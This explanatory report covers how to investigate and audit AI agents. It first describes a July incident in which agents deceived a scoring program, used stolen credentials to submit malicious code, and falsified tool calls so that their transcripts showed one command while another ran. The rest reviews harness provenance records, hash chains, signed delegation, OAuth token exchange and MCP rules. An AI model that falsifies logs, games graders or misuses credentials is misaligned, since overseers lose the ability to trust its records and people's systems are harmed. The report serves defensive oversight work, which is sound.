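Wijk and colleagues took their figures on motive from the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and labelled the reasons they found, and a transcript could have several labels. The labelling agents found an interest in the scoring program in 97 transcripts and an interest in solutions or records of other agents' attempts in 89. When asked to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scoring program for about 60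 agents and solutions or records for about 30.

The two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might want another agent's record either to copy its solution or to see how the program had scored it. Wijk and colleagues say they did not have time to check the labels in detail. Hugging Face was therefore not far wrong, since it identified a real motive that was probably the main one for a sizeable minority.

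However, the conclusion has some support besides the labels. Agents that can calculate the flag and believe their task is impossible have little reason to steal a solution. The messages agents sent each other, which are separate evidence from their private reasoning, also show that hundreds of them were working on ways to deceive the scoring program before the attack began.

The volume of text caused most of the other problems. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. These readers made errors and often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reader's report didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk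 and colleagues could not rule out that the AI readers had lied to them, particularly as some of the attackers ran on the same model.

The choice of transcripts mattered too. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later estimated that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. Wijk and colleagues did not discover that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts until the researchers received a larger set. The final set still lacked a little under a tenth of the agents' activity on the message board.

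The transcripts also didn't record when each action happened. To place events in order, the investigators found points where a transcript showed the time, such as the output of a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, though a few estimates were wrong by hours. They wouldn't have needed to estimate if the harness had timestamped each step.

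OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrase much of their evidence. Outsiders can't check the quotations because only OpenAI holds the transcripts. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, still objected to the terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have.

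### When the record of actions is false

The Hugging Face transcripts show that an action log can be false, which partly reverses the common assumption that the log is reliable and the reasoning doubtful. The agents learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls that agents falsified this way. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST".

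In its reasoning beside that command, the agent openly wrote that the trick had worked. Wijk and colleagues also searched for agents that planned to falsify their reasoning and found none. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The investigators suggest the agents may have been unconcerned because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so the models had little practice at making it look good for a reader.

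If so, the reasoning was informative partly because the agents did not expect anyone to use it against them. That may not last if companies begin to correct models for what their reasoning contains, or if models can shape their reasoning as well as Astra can. The receiving system's log is a better check on a falsified tool call, because the agent usually can't edit that log. Hugging Face's servers would have recorded the request they actually received, even if the transcript showed a different one.

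### A lead or a false explanation

METR wants investigators to have the agent's reasoning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks an inquiry should establish, among other things, how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident and whether it tried to deceive people. The July attack supports this view, because without the transcripts probably nobody would have discovered the imaginary check on which much of the agents' behaviour depended.

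The opposing worry is that recorded reasoning reads like an explanation, so people stop investigating once they have it. Crane accepted his agent's confession in much the same way. Wijk and colleagues' AI readers repeated an attacker's innocent-sounding description of its own code. *Astra is hard to monitor* goes further and predicts that within a year, companies will very probably no longer be able to rely on reading a model's reasoning as they do now.

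The evidence favours keeping the reasoning, provided investigators use it to find things they can check elsewhere. If the reasoning includes "the ticket asks for addresses", the investigator can open the ticket and check. She should give much less weight to a statement such as "I need the whole table to count the customers", because it gives her nothing to look up. She also should not rule out the ticket as an influence on the action just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

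If the company saved the full prompt, she can also test the cause directly, using the design of the planted-hint experiment. She disconnects the tools so that the runs have no real effects, then runs the model many times on the saved prompt and many times on the same prompt without the suspicious ticket. If the model asks for the whole table in 80 of 100 runs with the ticket and in 5 of 100 without it, the ticket was very probably the cause, regardless of the recorded reasoning. If it asks for the table about equally often in both, the fault is more likely to be a clumsy way of counting.

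This takes an afternoon for one conversation, but it needs the same version of the model, and suppliers withdraw old versions. Wijk and colleagues could not have done it for most of the agents they studied, because about 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

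## A fuller record kept by the software around the model: an experiment in auditing agents

Rerunning a saved prompt without the suspicious ticket works only if the ticket is in the prompt, and an agent that runs for days may act on text that is no longer there. Suppose svc-support reads the ticket on Monday and saves the note "tariff counts need the full customer table" to its long-term memory. On Thursday a manager asks for a count, the harness adds the note to the prompt, and the agent fetches 4,812 rows. Nothing in Thursday's prompt shows that the note came from a stranger's ticket.

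Shah and Kathrotia (2026), who both work at Google, propose in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the harness should record each time information moves like this. They built a prototype and tested it on 240 runs, planting a fault in half of them.

### What ordinary traces leave out

A trace is the step-by-step record of an agent's run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of traces of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The task is to use a trace to identify which agent caused the failure and at which step. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of the three methods first tried found the right step in 14.2% of cases.

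That figure dates from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The 2026 survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* lists about ten later papers on the problem, some of which turn the trace into a graph of which events affected which. A newer method, DeFA, works backward from the failure through such a graph. Shah and Kathrotia report that DeFA outperformed the other methods its authors tested on Who&When, but they don't give its score.

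Failure attribution may be difficult partly because the question assumes a single answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) starts from the observation that a failure can have several reasonable explanations, and offers 289 expert-labelled examples that allow for this. A benchmark that accepts only one answer per failure marks a method wrong for choosing a step that another expert might have blamed.

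A trace can also lack the information altogether. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checked recorded runs from three public collections with MonPoly, a program that tests whether a sequence of events obeys a rule. One rule was that an agent may delete something only after somebody has approved it. Together, five rules of this kind flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in one collection, AgentDojo, but also 29.3% of its harmless runs.

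The rules did badly because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so a rule against unapproved deletions flagged every deletion. Approvals appeared in 1.2% and 0.4% of the runs in the other two collections. None of the three collections had real timestamps, so nobody could use the data to check a rule such as "the customer must have consented within the past 24 hours".

Researchers built these collections to measure whether attacks succeed, so the gaps don't show that companies' logs are equally poor. The logs of Microsoft, AWS and OpenTelemetry include times but have no field for approvals, so a company that checked the deletion rule against them would have the same problem.

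Adding the field would not always be enough. In AgentDojo, the user only states a task at the start, so has no chance to approve later changes. For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues looked at τ-bench, a collection in which customer service agents must confirm changes with the customer, and found an approval before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. A support agent that works through tickets overnight, like the agents in AgentDojo, has nobody to ask for approval, so an approval field in its log would stay empty.

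### Why the harness should write the record

A model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so Shah and Kathrotia use ordinary code in the harness to write each record as information moves and save it where the agent can't change it. The harness is also the only program that handles the prompts, the tool calls and the saved notes.

The software around the model is also best placed to establish where a piece of text came from. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that flags a bank transfer if the payee has never appeared in the customer's account data. Compared with flagging all transfers, this cut the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70%. The researchers then planted one line of text, formatted like a directory entry, that named the attacker's account. The rule then accepted 94% of the transfers it had flagged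 before. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99% of cases.

The fix was to trust a name only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted line then worked against neither rule, and detection and false alarms did not change. The harness can match an answer to its lookup because it sent the lookup and received the answer. A program that reads only the text can't apply this test, because a forged answer may look the same as a real one. The test does not help if the attacker controls the directory itself.

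### Eight points where information moves

Shah and Kathrotia divide what an agent works with into the current prompt, the session history, the memory that lasts between sessions, and everything outside, such as files and databases. They identify eight ways information moves between these or to another agent. Many of the records use a hash, a short string calculated from a text. Changing the text changes its hash, so a stored hash can show whether a text is still the original.

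| Movement | What happens | What can go wrong | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool result or document enters the prompt | It contains an injected instruction | Source, trust label, hash, and the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rule files, tool descriptions and saved memories into the prompt | A written rule has no control behind it | Hashes of what it loaded, and the control that enforces each rule |
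| Compaction | The harness replaces older conversation with a summary | The summary omits a user's restriction | Restrictions and identifiers kept or dropped, and a pointer to the full text |
| Memory write | The agent saves a note | The note repeats an attacker's text | Source texts, writer, and result of any check |
| Consolidation | The harness merges saved notes | The merged note loses the limits on the original | Source notes, level of authority, and withdrawn notes |
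| Action | The agent makes a tool call | The call goes beyond what anyone approved | Tool, arguments, input sources, approval, number of times used, and time |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Part of the abandoned work survives | Identifiers of the restored copies, and effects that nobody can undo |
| Delegation | One agent hands a task to another | Errors and excess permissions go with it | Task, permissions and information passed, and the result |

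With these records, the investigator can trace Thursday's query back to Monday's ticket. The action record identifies the texts in the prompt, including the note. The context assembly record shows that the note came from memory. The memory write record identifies the ticket as the note's source, and the observation record labels the ticket as text from an outside customer. A log of tool calls alone would contain only the first of these four records, and that record would probably omit the input sources.

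The less obvious failures in the table have happened in tests. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which compaction preserved an average of only 17% of users' restrictions. In another, researchers tested 49 combinations of model and memory system. In 48 of them, consolidation kept a claim but dropped the limits on how the agent could use it.

After a rollback, even a complete copy of the prompt can be misleading. The server that runs a model may keep intermediate calculations, called the KV cache, to avoid processing the same text twice. If an agent abandons a plan and the harness deletes it from the conversation, but the server keeps the old calculations, the plan can still affect what the model does next. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the retained calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. They expect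 the problem mainly on servers that keep a session's state between requests. When a supplier hides its cache, the harness can only record that fact and resend the whole prompt in a way that prevents the server from reusing old calculations.

### One format for all the records

Every record has the same basic layout, with six groups of fields:

1. The kind of movement, the step, the session, the time and the hash of the previous record.
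2. The component that acted, the person responsible, the permission it used, and any approval, with a count of how often the agent has used it.
3. Identifiers, hashes and labels for the texts that went in.
4. The same for the texts that came out, with pointers to full copies.
5. The checks that the harness ran and their results, along with the restrictions then in force.
6. For actions and rollbacks, identifiers for the saved copies of files, conversation and memory, and for the server's cache.

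The count of uses in the second group prevents an agent from reusing an approval. If a manager approves one refund and the agent crashes and restarts, the agent may find the approval in its history and issue a second refund. A count stored outside the prompt survives the crash, so the harness can block the second refund.

The labels show how far to trust a text and how confidential it is, and they have to be kept when the text is rewritten. If the harness summarises forty trusted messages and one stranger's ticket together, the safe choice is to label the whole summary untrusted. After a few rounds of this, nearly everything in the prompt would be labelled untrusted and the label would be useless. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

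The records contain mostly identifiers and hashes, and the full text stays in a separate store with tighter access. This fits the argument for keeping prompts apart from the main log, but it conflicts with deleting them after a short period. Shah and Kathrotia say a company must keep any conversation that contributed to a saved note for as long as it keeps the note. If the company keeps svc-support's memory for a year but its conversations for only 30 days, the audit trail from Thursday's query would soon end at a deleted ticket.

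### The 240 runs

The prototype wraps all eight movements in code that makes a record and runs checks. Half of the 240 runs were benign, but not trivially so, since they included privileged actions with proper approval and rollbacks that worked. The other 120 contained planted faults, with 20 runs for each of six kinds:

- a document contained an injected instruction and false claims about its own source;
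- compaction dropped a user's restriction, either by omitting it or by rewording it;
- consolidation gave a note more authority than its source had;
- the agent reused an old approval after a rollback;
- a rollback left the server's cache in place;
- a second agent received permissions or untrusted data that it should not have had.

Shah and Kathrotia compared their records with two simpler schemes, one using OpenTelemetry's standard fields for AI systems and the other logging only tool calls. They also ran their own scheme in two versions. In one, ordinary code made all the checks. The full version also used a model to compare the texts, so it could catch restrictions that had changed in meaning. The table converts their percentages into numbers of runs.

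| Scheme | Faulty runs detected | Benign runs flagged | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry fields | 28 of 120 (23.3%) | 42 of 120 (35%) | 13 of 120 (10.8%) |
| Tool calls only | 20 of 120 (16.7%) | 0 | 20 of 120 (16.7%) |
| Records of all movements, ordinary code only | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 0 | 110 of 120 (91.7%) |
| Records of all movements, full version | 118 of 120 (98.3%) | 0 | 118 of 120 (98.3%) |

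The OpenTelemetry scheme flagged benign runs more often than faulty ones. Shah and Kathrotia explain that it had no lasting record of approvals, so it raised alarms about privileged actions that a user had approved. MonPoly had a similar problem with AgentDojo. The experiment in effect compares a trace with the extra fields to one without them, so the result doesn't count against OpenTelemetry as a format. Developers can add fields to it, and Shah and Kathrotia note that a harness could export their own records as OpenTelemetry spans.

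Recording took very little time. Seven of the eight movements took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds to record, and compaction took 81.6 because the harness has to compare the text before and after. The average record was 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand movements would produce about half a megabyte. These figures exclude the full texts and any check that needs a model, which adds a whole model call. Auditing an agent that works from screenshots also takes much more storage, since a thousand archived images can take up gigabytes.

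### How far planted faults generalise

The detection rates look less impressive in light of another part of the experiment. Shah and Kathrotia removed groups of fields from the full version and counted how many faults they could still trace to the right step. The number fell from 118 to 58 without the sources of each text, to 78 without the approvals and cache identifiers, and to 100 without the comparisons of text before and after rewriting.

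The losses are therefore 60, 40 and 18 runs, which add up to exactly 118. Each kind of fault had 20 runs, so it looks like catching three kinds depended entirely on the first group of fields, two on the second, and one on the third. The last loss would be 18 rather than 20 because even the full version missed two runs. Each planted fault seems to match a particular field that was meant to catch it.

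The experiment is good evidence that the fields work as intended and that a trace without them can't reveal these faults. It is weak evidence about the share of real failures they would catch, because a real agent can fail in ways nobody has designed a field for. A company also can't use the numbers to decide which fields to add first. The sources of texts appear most valuable here because the experimenters chose to involve them in half of the planted faults.

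A planted fault also has a known location, which a real fault may lack. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of AI-written security repairs that passed their tests but left the software vulnerable. People who judged where each repair had first gone wrong agreed more about the type of mistake than about the exact step. For the same reason, the 98.3% shouldn't be compared with the 14.2% from Who&When. Shah and Kathrotia couldn't test their scheme on Who&When because its traces don't contain the movements they wanted to record.

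The absence of false alarms is reassuring, but 120 benign runs are too few to rule out a low rate. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/120, or 2.5%. At that rate, a company whose agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day would get about 250 false alarms daily.

Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that their scheme still needs testing on live workloads. In a more demanding test, one team would plant faults in a working agent without telling the team that designed the records what the faults were. The overhead measurements should carry over best to live workloads, since calculating a hash takes the same time whether or not somebody planted the fault.

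### Hash chains

A detailed record has little value if somebody can quietly edit it after an incident. Shah and Kathrotia therefore link their records in a hash chain, in which the hash of each record also depends on the hash before it:

`h_i = H(record_i, h_(i-1))`

H is a hash function (here the standard SHA-256), and the chain begins from a fixed value, h_0. The following example uses invented four-character hashes, which are much shorter than real ones.

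| | Record | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | svc-support read ticket 31 | H(record 1, 0000) = a41c |
| 2 | svc-support requested the customer table | H(record 2, a41c) = 7be0 |
| 3 | svc-support received 4,812 rows | H(record 3, 7be0) = 19d5 |

Suppose an employee wants to hide ticket 31's role and changes the number in the first record to 12. An auditor who recalculates the first hash gets c8f2 instead of a41c, and knows somebody has altered the record. If the employee also replaces a41c with c8f2, the second record no longer matches, because H(record 2, c8f2) is not 7be0. The employee has to replace every hash to the end of the chain, and the last one will then differ from 19d5. An auditor can detect the deletion of the second record in the same way, because the third hash depends on it.

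All this depends on someone else having a copy of 19d5. An operator who controls the whole store can edit any record and recalculate every later hash, leaving a consistent chain. Deleting the most recent records is even easier, because no later records depend on their hashes. The usual safeguard is to send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system, Agent Flight Recorder, that can publish such hashes on a public ledger. It detected edits, deletions and changes of order in tests with synthetic data, but their threat model excludes an operator who controls the whole store.

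A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If an agent sends data through a channel that bypasses the harness, the records before and after that event still link together with no sign of a gap. Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged channels among the problems they haven't solved, along with attackers who flood the harness with events.

A hash chain also doesn't make a record true, and would have preserved the transcripts that some of OpenAI's agents falsified in July just as securely as accurate ones. Shah and Kathrotia assume that an attacker can't modify the harness. Somebody would need to test that assumption for agents as capable as these.

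A hash chain is most useful when outsiders doubt a company's account of an incident. If Amazon had regularly sent an auditor the latest hash of its agents' records, it could now show that nobody had edited the Kiro records after the outage.

### Signed records of who delegated what

Surapani and colleagues distinguish two graphs that an investigator might draw of an agent's work. One shows who passed authority to whom, and the other shows where information came from and went. Shah and Kathrotia's format has fields for both graphs, while two other designs each develop one of the graphs much further.

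*HDP* (Human Delegation Provenance; Dalugoda, 2026) describes a signed record of delegation. Dalugoda works at Helixar, a New Zealand company that publishes software for HDP. When a person starts a task, the issuing program creates a file that identifies the person, the session, and what the person authorised. The authorisation consists of a sentence in ordinary language and a set of fields, such as which tools the agent may use and whether it may send data over the network. The file normally expires after 24 hours. Dalugoda calls it a token, but it serves only as evidence and doesn't give access to any system.

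The issuer signs the file with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has changed it, without contacting a server. When one agent passes the task to another, it adds an entry, called a hop, that describes what it intends to do. The signature on each hop covers everything before it:

`s_k = Sign(root signature, hop_1, …, hop_(k-1), hop_k)`

Each hop's signature also covers the earlier hops and their signatures, so the signatures work like a hash chain. If somebody alters the second of five hops, the signatures on the second to fifth all fail. A recipient also checks that the file hasn't expired, belongs to the current session, and has no gaps in its numbering. However, these checks would apparently accept a file with its last hop removed, because no later signature depends on that hop.

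HDP would help most with identifying who made a request. If a manager's request started the svc-support task, the file would identify her and record that she wanted a count of customers on an old tariff. An action without a valid file would stand out immediately. Dalugoda cites a survey of 30 deployed agent systems in which only one signed its requests.

HDP would do less to explain why the agent fetched the table. It doesn't enforce the authorisation, so an agent can go beyond it. If a ticket misleads the agent, it may add a genuine hop with an innocent description such as "fetching customers to count tariffs", and every signature will be valid. Dalugoda acknowledges this limit. Reading the description is much like reading the model's reasoning, except that nobody can edit the description afterwards.

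Another weakness of the first version is that it signs every hop with the issuer's key, so a signature doesn't prove which agent wrote the hop. Either every agent has to ask the issuer to sign, or the issuer has to share its key. If it shares the key, one compromised agent could forge the entire file. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in the next version. His security argument rests on the mathematics of signatures, and he reports no trial with working agents under attack.

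### Graphs of what an action depended on

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, concentrate on where information came from. Their system, PCAS, records each message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, and draws an arrow from one event to another that depended on it. For any proposed action, PCAS follows the arrows backward and collects everything it reaches, which they call the backward slice:

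`slice(a) = all events from which a path of arrows leads to a`

A list ordered by time can't provide this when several agents work at once. Eleven model calls came just before svc-support's query. The backward slice would include the one that requested the query and leave out those from unrelated conversations.

PCAS also uses the graph before an action is taken. A program outside the model checks every proposed action against written rules and blocks it if its slice doesn't satisfy them. In one test, agents looked up drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration under a rule that each agent first needed a supervisor's approval. In 15 trials without PCAS, the agents made 40 unapproved lookups. With PCAS they made none and still answered all 15 questions correctly, although the average trial took 67 seconds instead of 59. The rule has the same form as the ones that Kekatos and colleagues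 couldn't check on AgentDojo. PCAS can check it here because the agents have a step for getting approval, and the graph records it.

Palumbo and colleagues first reported that PCAS raised compliance on customer service tasks from 48% to 93%. A revised version of the paper, which calls the system FORGE, reports smaller gains in completed tasks, from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. Strict rules can also prevent legitimate work. On AgentDojo, rules about the source of each instruction cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

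The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the code PCAS adds to the agent, and it depends on how good the rules are. Palumbo and colleagues wrote theirs by hand with the help of a model. PCAS cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote, but the graph would still help an investigator, because PCAS records events whether or not a rule covers them.

An arrow in the graph means only that one event could have influenced another. In practice, PCAS usually links an action to the latest message in the agent's conversation, and through it to everything earlier in that conversation. If the conversation contained forty tickets when the model requested the customer table, the slice includes all forty. Shah and Kathrotia's records have a similar limit, since they show that Monday's note was in Thursday's prompt but not that the agent acted because of it. To find the cause, the investigator would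 still have to rerun the model, leaving out one ticket at a time.

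## Tokens that name both the user and the agent

The harness can record that a manager's request led to a query, but the customer database in the svc-support example still receives only the shared account's credential. The database therefore can't distinguish the manager from the nightly program, or refuse a query because the manager isn't allowed to run it. It could do both if the agent presented a token that identified the manager as well as the agent. OAuth, a widely used family of standards for giving a program limited access to a service, defines a way to issue such a token.

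### How OAuth works

OAuth involves four parties: the user, the program that wants access (called the client), the service that holds the data, and an authorisation server, which signs people in and issues tokens. For an agent, the client is the harness. A user delegates access to it as follows:

1. The harness opens the user's browser at the authorisation server and asks for certain scopes.
2. The user signs in there and approves the request.
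3. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the harness with a short-lived code.
4. The harness sends the code to the authorisation server and proves its own identity.
5. The authorisation server returns an access token, which the harness attaches to its requests to the service.

The user types her password only at the authorisation server, so the agent never has it.

A program can also get a token for itself through the client credentials flow, which involves no browser or user. The program proves its identity to the authorisation server and receives a token that identifies only the program. This suits the nightly job that copies customer records, because the job doesn't act for any particular user. If an agent uses such a token, the database receives the identity of the program but not of the user who instructed it.

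### The svc-support query with token exchange

Suppose the company gives its agent its own identity, "support-agent", and leaves svc-support to the nightly program. A manager, Dana Reyes, signs in to the chat window and asks how many customers are still on an old tariff. The chat window now has a token that identifies Dana, but it was issued for the chat service, so the harness has to swap it for one that the customer database will accept.

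Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the standard way to do this, also known as RFC 8693. The harness sends the authorisation server Dana's token, the agent's own token, the name of the database and the scope it wants. The server checks both tokens against the company's policy and issues a new one. Decoded, it might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "customer-database",
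  "exp": 1789481520,
  "sub": "dana.reyes",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "scope": "customers:read"
}
```

The first three fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, and the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 14:12 on the day of the query). The "sub" field identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" identifies the agent. If the database logs both, its action log gains a name:

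`2026-09-15 14:07:32   support-agent for dana.reyes   READ   customers   4,812 rows   OK`

An investigator can now rule out the nightly program and knows whom to ask, but she still doesn't know what Dana typed or what the model had read. The log line could even mislead her, because the token records whose authority the agent used and not whose text influenced it. If a stranger's ticket in the same conversation caused the query, the log would still name Dana.

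Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation, as in this token, from impersonation, in which the agent receives a token that identifies only the user.

| Token | Who appears in the log | What an investigator can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Client credentials | support-agent | Who asked |
| Impersonation | dana.reyes | Whether Dana or the agent made the call |
| Delegation | support-agent for dana.reyes | What Dana asked for |

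Impersonation can easily happen by accident. The agent's token is optional in the exchange request, and a harness that sends only Dana's token gets back a new one without the "act" field. Even when the harness sends both, the authorisation server determines whether the new token names both Dana and the agent.

Dana's original token can also include a field called "may_act", which lists who may act for her. If it lists only support-agent, the authorisation server can refuse an exchange by any other program that has obtained her token.

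When one agent passes work to another, the second can exchange the token again. The new token's "act" field identifies the second agent and contains the first agent's "act" field, so the token includes the history of the delegation. But Jones and colleagues tell services to ignore the earlier agents when deciding whether to allow a request. A database that follows the standard therefore can't refuse a request because the company distrusts an earlier agent. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that there are no common rules for preserving or checking this history across several exchanges. It proposes six versions of such rules, but it is a draft with no official standing.

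An exchanged token also isn't tied to the one it came from, so if the company withdraws Dana's access at 14:08, the agent's token may still work until 14:12. The security trade publication SC Media suggests that buyers of identity products test for this by withdrawing one user's access in the middle of a task and checking whether every agent acting for her stops at once. Short expiry times limit the delay. Jones and colleagues' sample tokens last a minute in one case and an hour in another.

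### The overlap of three sets of permissions

A token with two names is useful for enforcement only if the receiving system takes both into account. Surapani and colleagues point out that a user may ask for something that the company's policy forbids the agent to do, and that the agent may have tools which a particular user has no right to use. The agent should therefore have only the permissions that both of them hold, and least privilege reduces these further to what the task needs:

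`allowed = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's needs`

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two sets. For Dana's question, the sets might be:

| Operation | Dana may | Agent may | Task needs | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read customer records | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Issue a refund | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reply to a ticket | No | Yes | No | No |

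The first two sets would not have prevented the read of 4,812 rows, since both Dana and the agent are allowed to read customer records. Only the third set excludes it. To enforce that, the harness would have to request a scope such as "customers:count" instead of "customers:read", and the database would have to distinguish between the two. The log would then show the agent's attempt to fetch the table as refused.

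Somebody has to turn Dana's sentence into a scope, and OAuth provides no method for doing so. If the model chooses the scope after it has read the tickets, a malicious ticket can influence the choice.

Combining requests can also give a token more permissions than intended. When a client asks for several scopes at several services, Jones and colleagues treat this as a request for every scope at every service. If the harness requests a single token to read the customer database and write to the ticket system, it is therefore asking to read and write at both, including permission to write to the customer database. Requesting two separate tokens would avoid this.

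### The rules for MCP

The 28 July revision of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth to the connection between an agent and its tools. The agent's software, called the client, first contacts the tool server without a token. The server rejects the request and replies with the location of the authorisation server and the scopes the request needs. The user then approves access in a browser, much as in the five steps above. The client must state which tool server the token is for, and that server must reject any token issued for another server.

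Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) explains that clients must also protect the code that passes through the browser. The client generates a secret before it opens the browser, and sends the authorisation server only a value calculated from it. It sends the secret itself when it exchanges the code for a token. Someone who intercepts the code can't exchange it without the secret.

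However, developers of MCP software don't have to support authorisation at all. Under the rules, tool servers that run on the user's own machine and talk directly to the assistant should take credentials from the machine's environment instead of using this procedure. Many coding assistants connect to tools this way. An engineer's assistant can therefore comply with MCP while using a broad token that the engineer has left in the environment.

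A tool server must not forward the tokens it receives to other services. Suppose Dana's agent connects to a tool server that searches the company's email. If the mail system accepted her token when that server forwarded it, any tool server she connected to could use her token to read her email. The tool server must instead obtain a separate token from the mail system's authorisation server.

The ban is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that the mail system receives Dana's identity. *OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, May 2026) notes that MCP forbids passing tokens through but leaves developers to work out how a tool server should act for the user at the next service. It cites an open request to add token exchange to the protocol. The July text on passing tokens through still requires only that the second token be separate, so a developer could comply by using one that identifies the tool server alone.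 The tool server would then have Dana's identity, but the mail system would receive only a service identity, like svc-support.

Under another rule, if an agent's token lacks a scope it needs partway through a session, the tool server should refuse the request and list the required scopes. The client should then request a new token that covers those scopes and all the ones it requested before. This saves the user from approving the same scopes repeatedly, but the agent's permissions grow over the session, and the procedure has no step for reducing them. Suppose Dana asks for a customer list in the morning and a refund at noon. When the agent reads a stranger's ticket that afternoon, it can still list customers and issue refunds. A harness can prevent this by starting each task with a fresh token.

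The first token can also be too broad. If the tool server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. The protocol's maintainers intend that list to contain only what basic use requires, so the token will be too broad if the server's developer has listed more than that.

### The AIMS draft

MCP covers only an agent's connection to its tools. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) try to cover an agent's whole identity. They work at companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI, and their model, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), contains no new protocol. They argue that too many people are inventing their own solutions when existing standards already meet most of the need.

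The draft went to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, including the one for token exchange. By 9 September 2026, the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted the draft and replaced it with a version under the group's own name. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, but it is still a draft and nobody has to follow it.

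In the July version, every agent has exactly one identifier and holds short-lived credentials that it can prove are its own. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents. When an agent acts for a user, its token identifies both the user and the agent.

They also say that a user's click on a harness's permission prompt doesn't count as authorisation by itself. The harness must turn the click into a decision by the authorisation server. The server could, for example, send a notification to Dana's phone and issue the token only if she accepts. An agent could then gain nothing by misreporting her click. They admit that the existing standard for such notifications is poorly suited to approvals that become necessary mid-task.

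For services made of many small programs, the draft recommends transaction tokens, each tied to the details of one operation. A thief who finds an ordinary access token in a log file might use it to start a new payment, but a transaction token for a £20 refund can't be used for a £2,000 refund or a second refund.

Kasselman and colleagues require companies to keep enough information to reconstruct what an agent did, and list what each audit event must contain:

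- the agent's identifier, and the user or system it acts for;
- the resource, the action, and whether the system allowed it;
- the time, and an identifier that links the event to others;
- any assessment of risk that affected the decision;
- any later withdrawal of access, and its cause.

This would record the approvals missing from the Microsoft, AWS and OpenTelemetry logs, at least for decisions that an authorisation server makes. But the list contains neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning, so the linking identifier helps to explain an action only if the company has also chosen to keep the conversation.

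### Keeping secrets out of the model's text

Kasselman and colleagues also say the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials. A model that can read a token may print it in a reply, save it in a note or be tricked into sending it to an attacker.

A credential broker is a program that stores secrets and adds them to the agent's outgoing requests. The agent asks for a connection by name, such as "GitHub", and writes its request without a token. The broker checks that the request is going to GitHub's address, attaches the token and sends it. An injected instruction can't make the agent send the GitHub token to another site, because the agent doesn't have it.

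Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker called Corvic Security Vault. They all work at Corvic, the company that makes it. On 27 September they ran code inside the product's restricted environment and looked for the secrets in 16 checks:

- A request to GitHub succeeded, although the code that made it contained no credential.
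- They found no secrets in the program's settings or in 12 places where credentials are commonly stored.
- Three websites that send back whatever they receive showed no sign of the token.
- Requests to two other companies' services went out without it.

All 16 checks gave the expected result, which is reasonable evidence that the basic mechanism works. But Corvic's staff chose the checks, and none involved a determined attacker. They didn't test, for instance, whether a permitted site could redirect a request and its token elsewhere. They also report that an economic data service rejected a request because the broker had put the key in the wrong part of it. No secret leaked, but centrally stored keys can still be set up incorrectly.

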